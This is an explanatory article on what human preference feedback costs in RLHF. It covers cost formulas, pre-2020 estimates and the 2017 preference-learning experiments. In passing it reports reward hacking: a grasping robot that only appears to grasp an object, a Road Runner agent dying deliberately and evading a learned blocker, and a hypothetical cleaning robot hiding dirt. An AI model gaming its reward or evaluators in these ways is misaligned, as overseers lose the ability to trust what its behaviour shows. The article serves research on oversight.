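# The predicted cost of human feedback and its replacement by AI-generated feedback

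## How preference learning works and how its human cost is counted

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgments about which of two outputs is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the judgments. Developers used RLHF to turn language models, which continue a text, into assistants that answer questions. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

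Human judgment takes time and money. Before 2020, researchers who wanted to train AI systems on human judgments worried that they would need more of them than anyone could afford. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught simulated robots new behaviors with about an hour of human time each (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Companies that built language assistants later hired large pools of contractors to provide judgments, and from 2022 AI models took over much of this work. The early worry was either a mistake or a fair estimate for methods that researchers then replaced, depending on which part of the cost one considers.

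### Goals that are easier to judge than to program

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the policy, by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function (usually a short piece of code) turns the result into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase these numbers. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want done have no score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The programmer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A rough definition is risky because training will push the policy toward whatever the code measures, even where that differs from what the programmer meant. A person could instead show the robot what to do, but it is hard to demonstrate a movement for a body with many joints and a nonhuman shape.

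For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The function multiplied a term for backward roll by a weighted sum of terms for height, joint movement and sliding. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained on a person's choices between pairs of video clips. Someone who couldn't write such a function can still see at a glance which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

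Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF depends on good behavior being easier to recognize than to specify. Lambert (2025) similarly observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. He adds that this is also true of AI models, which is part of why a model can stand in for a human judge.

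### The training loop

Take the task of summarizing posts from an internet forum, as in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already write passable summaries. From there the work goes in a circle:

1. The policy writes two summaries of the same post.
2. A judge reads them and picks the better one. One such judgment is a comparison, or preference label.
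3. Developers use the collected comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a single summary and returns a number predicting how highly a judge would rate it.
4. The policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward text with higher scores.

Developers then repeat the process with the improved policy, or run all the steps at the same time. In the fourth step, they often penalize the policy for moving far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and optimizing the policy too strongly for its scores will lead the policy to exploit its errors.

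The reward model makes the method affordable. A policy needs feedback throughout training, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive for people to supply all that feedback directly. With a reward model, people judge a small sample of the behavior and the model scores the rest.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between two clips instead of grading each one because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, although a choice carries little information. Some developers ask for slightly more, such as a position on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons themselves,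 without a separate reward model, but it still needs somebody to make those comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison yields a choice, while the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams and chess players. It assigns each output a hidden score. If output A has the score a and output B has the score b, then

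**P(judge prefers A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))**

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a judge picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when A scores 3 points higher. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

To train a reward model, developers apply the formula in reverse, starting from the judges' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most likely. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice, and developers adjust the model to lower the average loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

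Because all outputs are scored on one scale, the scores also predict the result for pairs that nobody has compared. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A should beat C about 88 percent of the time. The reward model computes its score from the content of an output, so it can also score text that no person has read. How accurately it does this has to be tested, because the formula does not guarantee it.

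The formula also simplifies how people behave. As the gap between two scores widens, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the lower-scored output shrinks toward zero, but real judges make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10 percent chance that the judge had answered at random. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, so Bradley–Terry, though common, isn't necessary. They propose an alternative built from ordinary binary classifiers that also learns from preference labels.

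### On-policy and reusable labels

A judge's preference between two summaries remains valid as training continues, because the two texts don't change. But the policy does change, and it eventually writes summaries unlike either of them, perhaps with faults that neither had. The reward model then has to extrapolate from old comparisons. Researchers therefore distinguish on-policy feedback, which consists of judgments of the current policy's outputs, from labels that they collected earlier or on other models and would like to reuse.

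Christiano and colleagues tested gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback during training.

There is less evidence for language models. Lambert reports that developers assume on-policy data is best, though they use the term loosely to mean outputs from the current family of models, not just the latest version. He acknowledges that the need for such data is "not well documented" and infers it partly from what large developers do. Meta, for example, collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

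Old labels keep some value. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open language models on summary comparisons from a 2020 OpenAI project that predates all three. After training on 10,000 of these comparisons, each model wrote summaries that an AI judge favored more often than those it had written before. Using one dataset for several models spreads its cost over all of them. Labels that suit only one version of one policy have to be bought again, and the number of purchases multiplies nearly everything else in the budget.

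### Counting the human cost

The human cost of a project can be broken down as follows:

**human cost = rounds of collection × comparisons per round × judges per comparison × time per judgment × hourly pay + fixed costs**

This accounting identity is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict how many comparisons a task will require or whether the judgments will be any good. Leaving out pay and fixed costs gives the hours of human time, which is often a more useful unit for comparing experiments. The oversight budget is the amount of human evaluation available for a training run.

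Modest individual figures can multiply into a large labeling cost. Suppose a hypothetical project needs 10,000 comparisons, each taking 2 minutes, from judges who earn $20 an hour. The work takes about 333 hours and costs about $6,700. If the developers want three judges for each pair, so that two can outvote a careless third, they pay $20,000. If they also collect new labels for each of five successive versions of the policy, they pay $100,000 for 5,000 hours of work.

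The time each judgment takes can change the total cost just as much. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to choose between two short clips. At four seconds a judgment, the $100,000 project would cost about $3,300.

Published prices usually combine several factors, so a price per label means little unless one knows what it includes. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human-labeled pair, counting only annotators' labor. They derived the figure from an earlier data collection in which crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. At $20 an hour, $1.30 pays for just under four minutes of work. Lambert gives a range for 2026 of about $1 to more than $10 per prompt. A second judge, a longer text or an expert's wage would each be enough to move a project up that range.

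A developer who lowers one factor may also raise another. Casper and colleagues observe that evaluators paid a fixed sum per example have a reason to cut corners, and the time they save may be offset by a need for more judges. In the 2017 experiments, shortening clips below one or two seconds did not noticeably reduce the time a person needed for each label, while longer clips made each label more informative. Shorter clips would therefore have required more comparisons, each taking nearly as long.

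When a project buys several kinds of judgment, its total cost is the number of each kind multiplied by its price, added together. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies learning from human judgments of AI outputs under a fixed budget. A preference costs 1 unit, and a full label, which is a preference together with the true answer, costs ρ units, where ρ is greater than 1. The budget B then limits the mix: ρ × (number of full labels) + (number of preferences alone) ≤ B. The AI outputs themselves count as free.

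Fixed costs cover instructions, screening of judges and quality checks. They were small in 2017, when contractors received one or two sentences about each task. For commercial language models, Lambert describes complex instruction documents with many corner cases. He says labels arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, with the first batches used for calibration. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of these early batches because of poor quality. His example is a contract of about $500,000, at the smaller end of the market. Discarded labels count toward comparisons per round because the buyer still pays for them.

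### What changes with an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that receives instructions and two outputs and chooses between them. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the instructions include written principles. Providers charge for such a model by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, so the cost calculation uses tokens instead of minutes.

| Factor | Human judges | AI judge |
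|---|---|---|
| Rounds of collection | Times that developers gather new labels | Unchanged |
| Comparisons per round | Pairs of outputs | Unchanged |
| Judges per comparison | People per pair | Votes per pair, from one model or several |
| Effort per judgment | Minutes | Tokens read and written |
| Price of effort | Hourly pay | Price per token |
| Fixed costs | Instructions, screening, quality checks | Prompt or principles, choice of model, human checks of its verdicts |

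Banerjee and colleagues published detailed costs for AI-generated feedback. They used the open model Qwen-3-32B to choose between the two replies in each of 105,882 pairs. This took 958 million input tokens at $0.29 per million and 1,313 million output tokens at $0.59 per million, for a total of $1,052.67, or about one cent a pair. Generating the conversations beforehand cost $15.56. Lambert gives a similar figure for a label from a frontier model, less than a cent. At one cent a pair, the five rounds of 10,000 comparisons in the invented project would cost $500 instead of $100,000, before fixed costs.

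That cent paid for 32 votes on each pair, with the order of the replies shuffled, so a single vote cost about three hundredths of a cent. The number of votes per comparison still affects the total cost, but a developer can collect ten times as many as with human judges at little expense. However, 32 votes from one model provide less information than 32 independent judgments. On average, 92 percent of the votes matched the majority for their pair. Repeated voting averages out a model's random variation, but it cannot correct a bias that all the votes share.

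AI judges make it cheaper to run more rounds and collect more comparisons, but they don't reduce the need for either, because the policy still changes during training and the reward model still needs enough pairs to learn from. People also still have to write the AI judge's instructions and may do some labeling. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labeled 50 comparisons per task by hand to check the separate model used for evaluation. This work need not grow with the number of comparisons, so when a model does the comparing, most of the remaining human cost is in the fixed term.

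## What researchers before 2020 expected human judgment to cost

Researchers who warned before 2020 that human judgment would cost too much seldom said how much. Most described a general difficulty or proposed research into methods that would need less human time. The most specific figures come from a 2017 paper about Atari games and a footnote in a 2018 research agenda, but neither is an estimate for comparisons between two outputs.

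### Feedback that fits only one system

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the paper on the 2017 robot experiments, wrote an essay on the website Arbital, *Efficient feedback*, about why it might be hard to make feedback cheap. The Arbital copy is undated, but Christiano probably wrote it in 2015 or 2016, since he treats as untested a method that he and his colleagues published in 2017.

He starts with image classification, where people label a set of pictures once and developers can then train any number of models on those labels. Developers lose this advantage when they want a system to produce outputs that people would rate highly and many different outputs are possible. Two systems will give different outputs, so ratings of one system's outputs are of little use for training the other. The same happens when a system acts in an environment, because different systems end up in different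 situations.

Christiano's example is a system that answers questions. Developers could pay people to write good answers and train the system to imitate those answers. They could reuse the answers, but the system would get no credit for a good answer that differed from the human one. It would not learn to do better than the people it imitated, or to admit that it didn't know a common-sense fact instead of guessing. In conversation, people would also tell it things they rarely tell each other, such as a detailed explanation of the error it had just made.

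Developers could instead ask people to score the answers that the system actually gives. But developers could not stockpile these scores for the next system, and they would have to keep buying new ones as the current system changed. Christiano wrote that acquiring all this data "seems expensive". He was worried about the number of rounds of collection in the cost formula, but he gave no figure for that or any other factor.

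Later results on Pong and on reused summary comparisons only partly support his view. Feedback does go out of date, but some of it remains useful for other systems.

Christiano thought the cost of human feedback was already an obstacle to experiments and might remain one in the long term. One project he had in mind was training systems to explain their own behavior. The right explanation may depend on the system giving it, so people would have to provide new judgments for each system.

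Paul Christiano also expected the cost to rise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from technology, recommended a $50,000 grant for his work on human oversight. In the project summary, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, he writes that meaningful human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI becomes more capable. The summary gives no starting price or rate of increase.

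The Arbital essay is mainly a research agenda, and Christiano proposed three ways to get more out of each judgment:

- **A learned evaluator.** Developers train what they now call a reward model, in parallel with the question-answering system.
- **Active learning.** Developers ask people only about the cases in which an answer would be most informative.
- **Semi-supervised learning.** Developers combine a small amount of human feedback with the large amounts of labeled and unlabeled data that they already have.

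Christiano considered training the evaluator on comparisons as well as scores. As the system improved, a person could keep choosing the better of two answers, while scores would need constant adjustment. He called the evaluator a very straightforward idea in some sense, but suspected it would be hard to make work well.

Active and semi-supervised learning were standard research topics, but researchers usually studied them for problems with few ordinary labels. Christiano expected developers to have plenty of ordinary labels but too little on-policy feedback, and he did not think existing techniques were good enough for this. Christiano (2017) still listed semi-supervised learning under "many problems to solve" in slides dated January, a few months before the comparison experiments appeared.

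### An oversight budget

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists the expense of human evaluation as one of five practical problems for research on AI accidents. Its discussion of that problem draws heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, a coauthor, titled "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", which must therefore date from 2016 or earlier.

Amodei and colleagues describe an office-cleaning robot whose developers want its work to satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can inspect every training example for that long, so the developers have to use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on these signals could do well by hiding the mess. Amodei and colleagues wanted more efficient ways to use a "limited oversight budget", for instance by combining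 a few thorough evaluations with frequent use of a quick but imperfect substitute.

The high cost here comes from the time each judgment takes. If a thorough inspection took three hours, 10,000 of them at $20 an hour would cost $600,000, or 90 times as much as the same number of two-minute judgments. Amodei and colleagues did not calculate such costs. They named the constraint but did not say how large the budget was or how far a typical project would exceed it.

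Amodei and colleagues described the research problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent (the policy and the system that runs it) receives its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but researchers measure its performance over all of them. In one version, the rewarded episodes are random. In the version they found most interesting, the agent can request the reward where it would be most useful.

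An agent could ignore every episode without a reward, but it would then learn very slowly. The challenge is to use those episodes to learn almost as fast as if people had evaluated all of them. One way is to train a model to predict the missing rewards. Another is to learn which easily obtained signals can be trusted, and when. A cleaning robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed evaluation, and later that a check for visible dirt usually agrees with the user's answer. Sweeping dirt under the rug would break that agreement, so a robot that relied on the agreement to predict its real reward would have a reason not to hide the dirt.

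Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and giving the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes. The next step would be Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests for the reward. If agents learned efficiently enough, a person could then supply the rewards for a more complex task. The 10 percent was a setting for a first test, not an estimate of how much feedback developers could pay for. Someone judging a tenth of the frames in a run of 100 million would still have to judge 10 million.

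Researchers also considered asking people for fewer, broader inputs. In distant supervision, people provide general facts or rough rules, such as that the average sentence contains at least one noun, and the system derives many weak labels from them. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent makes a few high-level decisions and delegates the details to other agents, which it rewards for completing their parts. People would need to reward only the top-level agent, and AI systems would generate the rest of the feedback.

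Other researchers made the cost of feedback part of the learning problem. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which Krueger, Leike and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2016, an agent sees its reward only if it chooses to pay for it. If paying costs 1 point and the information would improve the agent's later choices by 5 points, it should pay. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where learning how a patient fared requires expensive medical tests. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, called the human labor of constructing rewards "a significant cost" and observed that a person need not supply a reward that the agent can already predict. Both papers studied how an agent should respond to a given cost and did not estimate what people's time would cost in practice.

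### Watching for catastrophes in Atari games

Amodei and colleagues had mentioned that a person could check an agent's risky actions before it carried them out. This looked especially demanding, because there might be too many actions to check, or they might come too fast. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built such a system and calculated how much human time it would need. They studied intervention, in which a person watches the agent continuously and blocks any catastrophic action, rather than preference comparison, in which a person chooses between two outputs. The goal was to complete training without a single catastrophe.

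Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Saunders and Sastry watched the agent themselves, for about four and a half hours per game. They slowed the game down, and when the agent was about to do something catastrophic, they substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. The computer recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then trained a second model, the blocker, to imitate these decisions. The blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and the game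 ran at normal speed.

The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50. It had to stay in place, because agents that were only penalized for catastrophes never stopped causing them altogether. In Pong, this happened because agents learned to avoid the bottom of the screen but gradually forgot that going there was penalized. If people had been the only safeguard, they would have had to keep watching for as long as the agent kept learning.

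To estimate the human time for harder cases, Saunders and colleagues used this formula:

**human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed**

An observation is one situation with the action that the agent proposes. The last factor is the number of attempted catastrophes that the blocker needs as training examples. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough:

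- **Pong, as tested:** 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.
- **Pong, with an agent that already avoids the bottom of the screen:** 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

The figure of 100,000 comes from the same experiment. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area and tried to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations. Saunders and colleagues estimated that if the agent had been this careful from the start, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game, the person would have had to watch for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples.

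Their other extrapolation is for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. They estimated that an agent of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take about two and a half years without a break. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to a game as varied as Minecraft.

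A person would spend nearly all of the 110 days looking at every observation while waiting for dangerous actions to come up by chance. Labeling 120 catastrophes at 0.8 seconds each takes only 96 seconds. Even if the blocker also needed ten times as many safe examples, the labeling would take less than 20 minutes. At 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues considered the limit for a human, the whole job would still take about 14 days. A more capable agent can make the job longer, because it learns sooner to avoid catastrophes, which then become rarer in the data.

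Preference comparison avoids most of this waiting because the judge sees clips of behavior after it happens, and a pair of clips can be informative even if neither shows anything dangerous. The method also tolerates some mistaken judgments, whereas a single missed catastrophe would have defeated the purpose of Saunders and colleagues' system. The 110-day forecast is therefore specific to their way of supervising an agent and can't be applied to RLHF.

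Whether 110 days is too much also depends on who pays. It comes to about 2,670 hours, which would cost roughly $53,000 at $20 an hour. Banerjee and colleagues based their price estimate on crowdworkers who were paid more than that. Two researchers could not have spent that long teaching an agent one simple rule, but a company could have hired people to do it. More complicated rules would have needed more examples, but Saunders and colleagues did not estimate how many.

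Some of their results suggest that the same human time could achieve more than the formula implies. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to agents with other designs, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden area. The same labels could protect several agents, because whether a move is forbidden doesn't depend on which agent makes it. Christiano's worry about buying feedback again for each system applies less to such rules.

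In Road Runner, label quality mattered a great deal. Agents in this game can learn to die at a precise moment so that they repeat the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die, in the top right corner of the screen, which the blocker didn't recognize. The researchers looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker without adding new observations, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

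Saunders and colleagues presented the high cost as a reason to look for better techniques. An agent could seek out catastrophes early in training, so the person overseeing it would see more of them per hour. The person could explain why an action was catastrophic, which would take longer per label but might reduce the number of examples needed. The person could also take breaks while the agent was in familiar territory and return when it was about to enter a new room. This would require a program that decides when to call the person back and never misses a new kind of danger.

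### The budget for a reward model

By 2018, researchers knew that an hour of comparisons could be enough to teach a simulated robot a new behavior, but not how much feedback harder tasks would need. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) listed the amount of feedback first among five challenges for training agents with reward models. With unlimited data from the right situations, they reasoned, a large enough model could learn the correct reward function, if necessary by storing every case in a table. The question was whether developers could make a reward model accurate enough with the data they could produce or label "within a realistic budget".

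Leike and colleagues did not say what budget would be realistic, but said that this depends on how well a model generalizes to cases it has not seen. The better it generalizes, the fewer labels developers have to buy.

They also wanted the method to be economical compared with other ways of training. If an agent that follows its user's intentions costs more to build than one that doesn't, developers have an incentive to build the second kind. Even a developer who could afford the feedback might be at a disadvantage against a competitor who did without it.

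Leike and colleagues saw one possible saving, because non-experts can often judge the results of tasks that only experts can demonstrate. But some remedies for other problems would require more feedback. People would have to keep judging during training, which Leike and colleagues warned could be "prohibitively expensive" unless the agent helped to determine when it needed feedback. Developers could also search for behavior that fools the reward model and have people label it, but this might require more data than developers could afford.

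For some tasks, a single judgment would be expensive. Leike and colleagues imagined training an agent to write fantasy novels, where the user would have to read a whole book before rating it. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes more than six and a half hours to read, so one rating would cost about $130 at $20 an hour. They proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people train AI assistants on simpler tasks and then use them to help with the evaluation, for example by summarizing the plot.

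Leike and colleagues also gave a reason why few human judgments might be needed. An agent that had learned a broad range of real-world tasks might have needed to learn concepts such as cooperation, fairness and what other people are thinking. People would then only have to convey what they wanted using concepts the agent already had, which could take much less effort than teaching it everything from the beginning. They had no experiment to support this possibility, and they also saw a reason to doubt it. Image classifiers make mistakes on slightly altered pictures that would not fool a person, which suggests that an agent may solve tasks in ways people don't expect. In that case, developers might need to change how the model learns as well as collect more labels.

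This conjecture and Christiano's expectation that human control would become more expensive as AI improved could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A more capable agent may need fewer judgments to understand what people want, while its work becomes longer and harder to judge. The total cost would then depend on whether the number of judgments fell faster than the time per judgment rose.

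Leike and colleagues calculated only one price in dollars, in a footnote about existing data. Films and books contain a great deal of information about what people want, but most of it lacks the annotations developers would need to use it directly as reward labels. The footnote gives the total length of all films over 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database as about 500,000 hours. Annotating them would cost about $50 million, assuming ten hours of work for each hour of film and pay of $10 an hour.

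That is 5 million hours, enough for 150 million comparisons at two minutes each. But Leike and colleagues were pricing the annotation of an existing collection, which developers could pay for once and reuse for many agents. They did not estimate how much of it a reward model would need, or how much on-policy feedback people would have to give afterwards.

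## How the 2017 experiments learned tasks from about an hour of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games, and three behaviors they invented. The robot tasks and games were standard benchmarks with built-in scores. The researchers hid the scores from the policy, so it had to learn the goal from choices between clips. They then used the scores to measure how well it had learned. On all eight robot tasks, policies that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as policies that learned from the score itself. Each Atari game took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven.

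### From one choice to many rewards

The contractors worked from short instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Before comparing clips of an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They watched two clips at a time, each lasting one to two seconds, and pressed an arrow key for left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted half for each clip, and the system discarded the pairs that people couldn't judge.

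The reward model predicts a reward for every time step, and a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of these rewards. An Atari clip has 25 steps, so each comparison of two clips helps adjust 50 predicted rewards. If people keep choosing clips in which the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, the model learns to predict a high reward for those moments, including in play that nobody watches.

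The policy practiced while people compared clips and the reward model trained on their choices. To choose which clips to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. The system drew ten candidate pairs for each pair it would show and kept those on which the three models disagreed most about the winner. When all three already predict the same choice, a person's answer is less likely to improve the models.

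Labeling continued throughout training but slowed down. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons came from a policy that still acted at random. The rate then fell to about one-eleventh of its initial value by the end, so roughly half of the other 5,000 comparisons were made in the first quarter of training. The reward model used only the latest 3,000, to give enough weight to the policy's recent behavior. By the end of a run, it no longer used the oldest 2,500 human comparisons.

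An Atari run took about a day, and people had to be available during it. Contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet but did not always work at the planned rate. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of one Hopper run to a contractor who did not keep to the schedule.

### Checking the hour

The contractors' average of three to five seconds per comparison makes it possible to check the reported times:

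| Task | Comparisons | Time at 3–5 seconds each | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot benchmark | 700 | 35–58 minutes | 30 minutes to 5 hours for all benchmarks |
| Atari benchmark | 5,500 | 4.6–7.6 hours | As above |
| Backflip | 900 | 45–75 minutes | Less than an hour |
| Running on one leg | 800 | 40–67 minutes | Less than an hour |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | 65–108 minutes | About an hour |

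The figures are consistent if people worked near the fast end of the range, since five hours for 5,500 comparisons allows 3.3 seconds for each. Elsewhere in the paper, Christiano and colleagues give a minimum of 15 minutes instead of 30. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because it would allow only 1.3 seconds for each of 700 comparisons, less than the length of one robot clip.

Christiano and colleagues give two figures for the share of the policy's experience that people judged. In one version of their abstract it is about 0.1 percent, and in the others it is less than 1 percent. The 0.1 percent figure looks too low. In Atari, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which contain 275,000 steps, so they saw at most 0.55 percent of the 50 million steps in a run. For the backflip, they compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips. That is 45 minutes of video, or about 1 percent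 of the roughly 70 hours of experience that OpenAI reports for the policy.

Christiano and colleagues write that the reward model reduced the amount of interaction needed from people by roughly three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. The factor depends on whether one counts judgments or hours. A person who judged every step of an Atari run would make 50 million judgments instead of 5,500, about 9,000 times as many. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps are 926 hours of play, about 185 times the five hours spent on comparisons. For the backflip, the factor in hours is at least 70. A budget depends on hours, so two orders of magnitude is a better estimate of the reduction.

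In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of work at the US minimum wage would cost about $36, and a day on a rented computer about $25. Watching all 926 hours at the same wage would have cost about $6,700. They concluded that reducing the labeling further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as the feedback. The conference version of the paper contains neither the calculation nor this conclusion.

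The $61 covers one successful run by people who had already made the system work. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a programmer's side project to rebuild the system, which took eight months instead of the planned three and required about $850 of computing. The programmer spent most of the working time finding errors. Late in the project, the programmer repeated a successful run on a very simple task, moving a dot to the center of a square, and found that the same settings worked only one time in three. At those odds, a developer who collected new human comparisons for each attempt would expect to pay three times as much for labor per success.

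### People and perfect judges

Much of the evidence in the paper comes from a program that always chose the clip with the higher hidden score. Christiano and colleagues could rerun this program freely, and they averaged the results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game. They ran each benchmark only once with human judges, so a difference between the human and program results on any single task could be luck.

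Human comparisons were usually somewhat less useful than synthetic ones. On the robot tasks, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient. In most games, 5,500 human comparisons gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from 5,500 synthetic ones, and often about the same as those from 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run labeled inconsistently, and labeling came in bursts that left some stages of training with few comparisons.

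Training on human comparisons worked better than training on the score in two tasks. For a four-legged robot, the judges' instructions were to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely scores because it seldom overtakes another car, but human judges also rewarded it for getting closer to the cars ahead.

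In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level with human feedback, although with synthetic feedback it eventually performed nearly as well as normal reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. Short clips are quick to judge, but here they may have left out what the judge needed to see. OpenAI describes another experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

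The researchers themselves, rather than contractors, judged the clips for all three invented behaviors, which are the most quoted results and include the backflip taught in under an hour. They knew how the system worked and what they wanted from it, and they did not test whether people without that knowledge could have taught a backflip as quickly. These behaviors also have no built-in score, so the evidence of success is a set of videos.

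Later work on robot tasks also found a modest gap between human and scripted labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. The scores differed by less than two points on four robot-arm tasks, where the human labels came from people who did not work in robotics. The largest drop was on a walking task, from 108.1 with scripted labels to 90.8 with human ones.

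### What made each comparison count

Christiano and colleagues used synthetic judgments to test the system with one part removed or changed at a time. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. They also replaced the comparisons with each clip's exact total score, which in principle contains more information. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in size that they were hard for the reward model to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

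The endless Pong rallies came from another of these tests, in which the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the real goal, and the policy maximized that part.

Choosing pairs by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks the policy did worse than when the system picked pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation. They write that the system would ideally estimate how much an answer would improve the policy, which is harder to calculate.

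The learned evaluator accounts for most of the saving in these experiments, out of the three ways to save human effort that Christiano had proposed earlier. Active learning, which here meant choosing pairs by disagreement, was unreliable. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice and slowed their updates to the reward model. They also tried a leading semi-supervised method, which let the reward model learn from unlabeled game frames, but it saved few labels and made training less stable.

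Researchers later reduced the number of comparisons by changing how the policy learns. *PEBBLE* (2021) describes a Hopper backflip learned from 50 comparisons instead of 900, again with the researchers as judges. The policy first seeks out unfamiliar situations, with no task to learn, so that the first clips people see show varied behavior. The system also stores all past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can learn from it again. Choosing pairs by disagreement helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but didn't help with two simpler tasks.

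The number of comparisons needed for a backflip, 900, therefore depended on the 2017 system as much as on the task. Still more recent methods need less human feedback because another model labels the easy comparisons. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports a reduction of up to 80 percent on robot-arm tasks.

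### Games that comparisons alone did not teach

Ibarz and colleagues extended the method to nine Atari games, including three that require a lot of exploration: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They trained policies with 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 or 6,800 comparisons. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, the labeling would take 1.5 to 9 hours.

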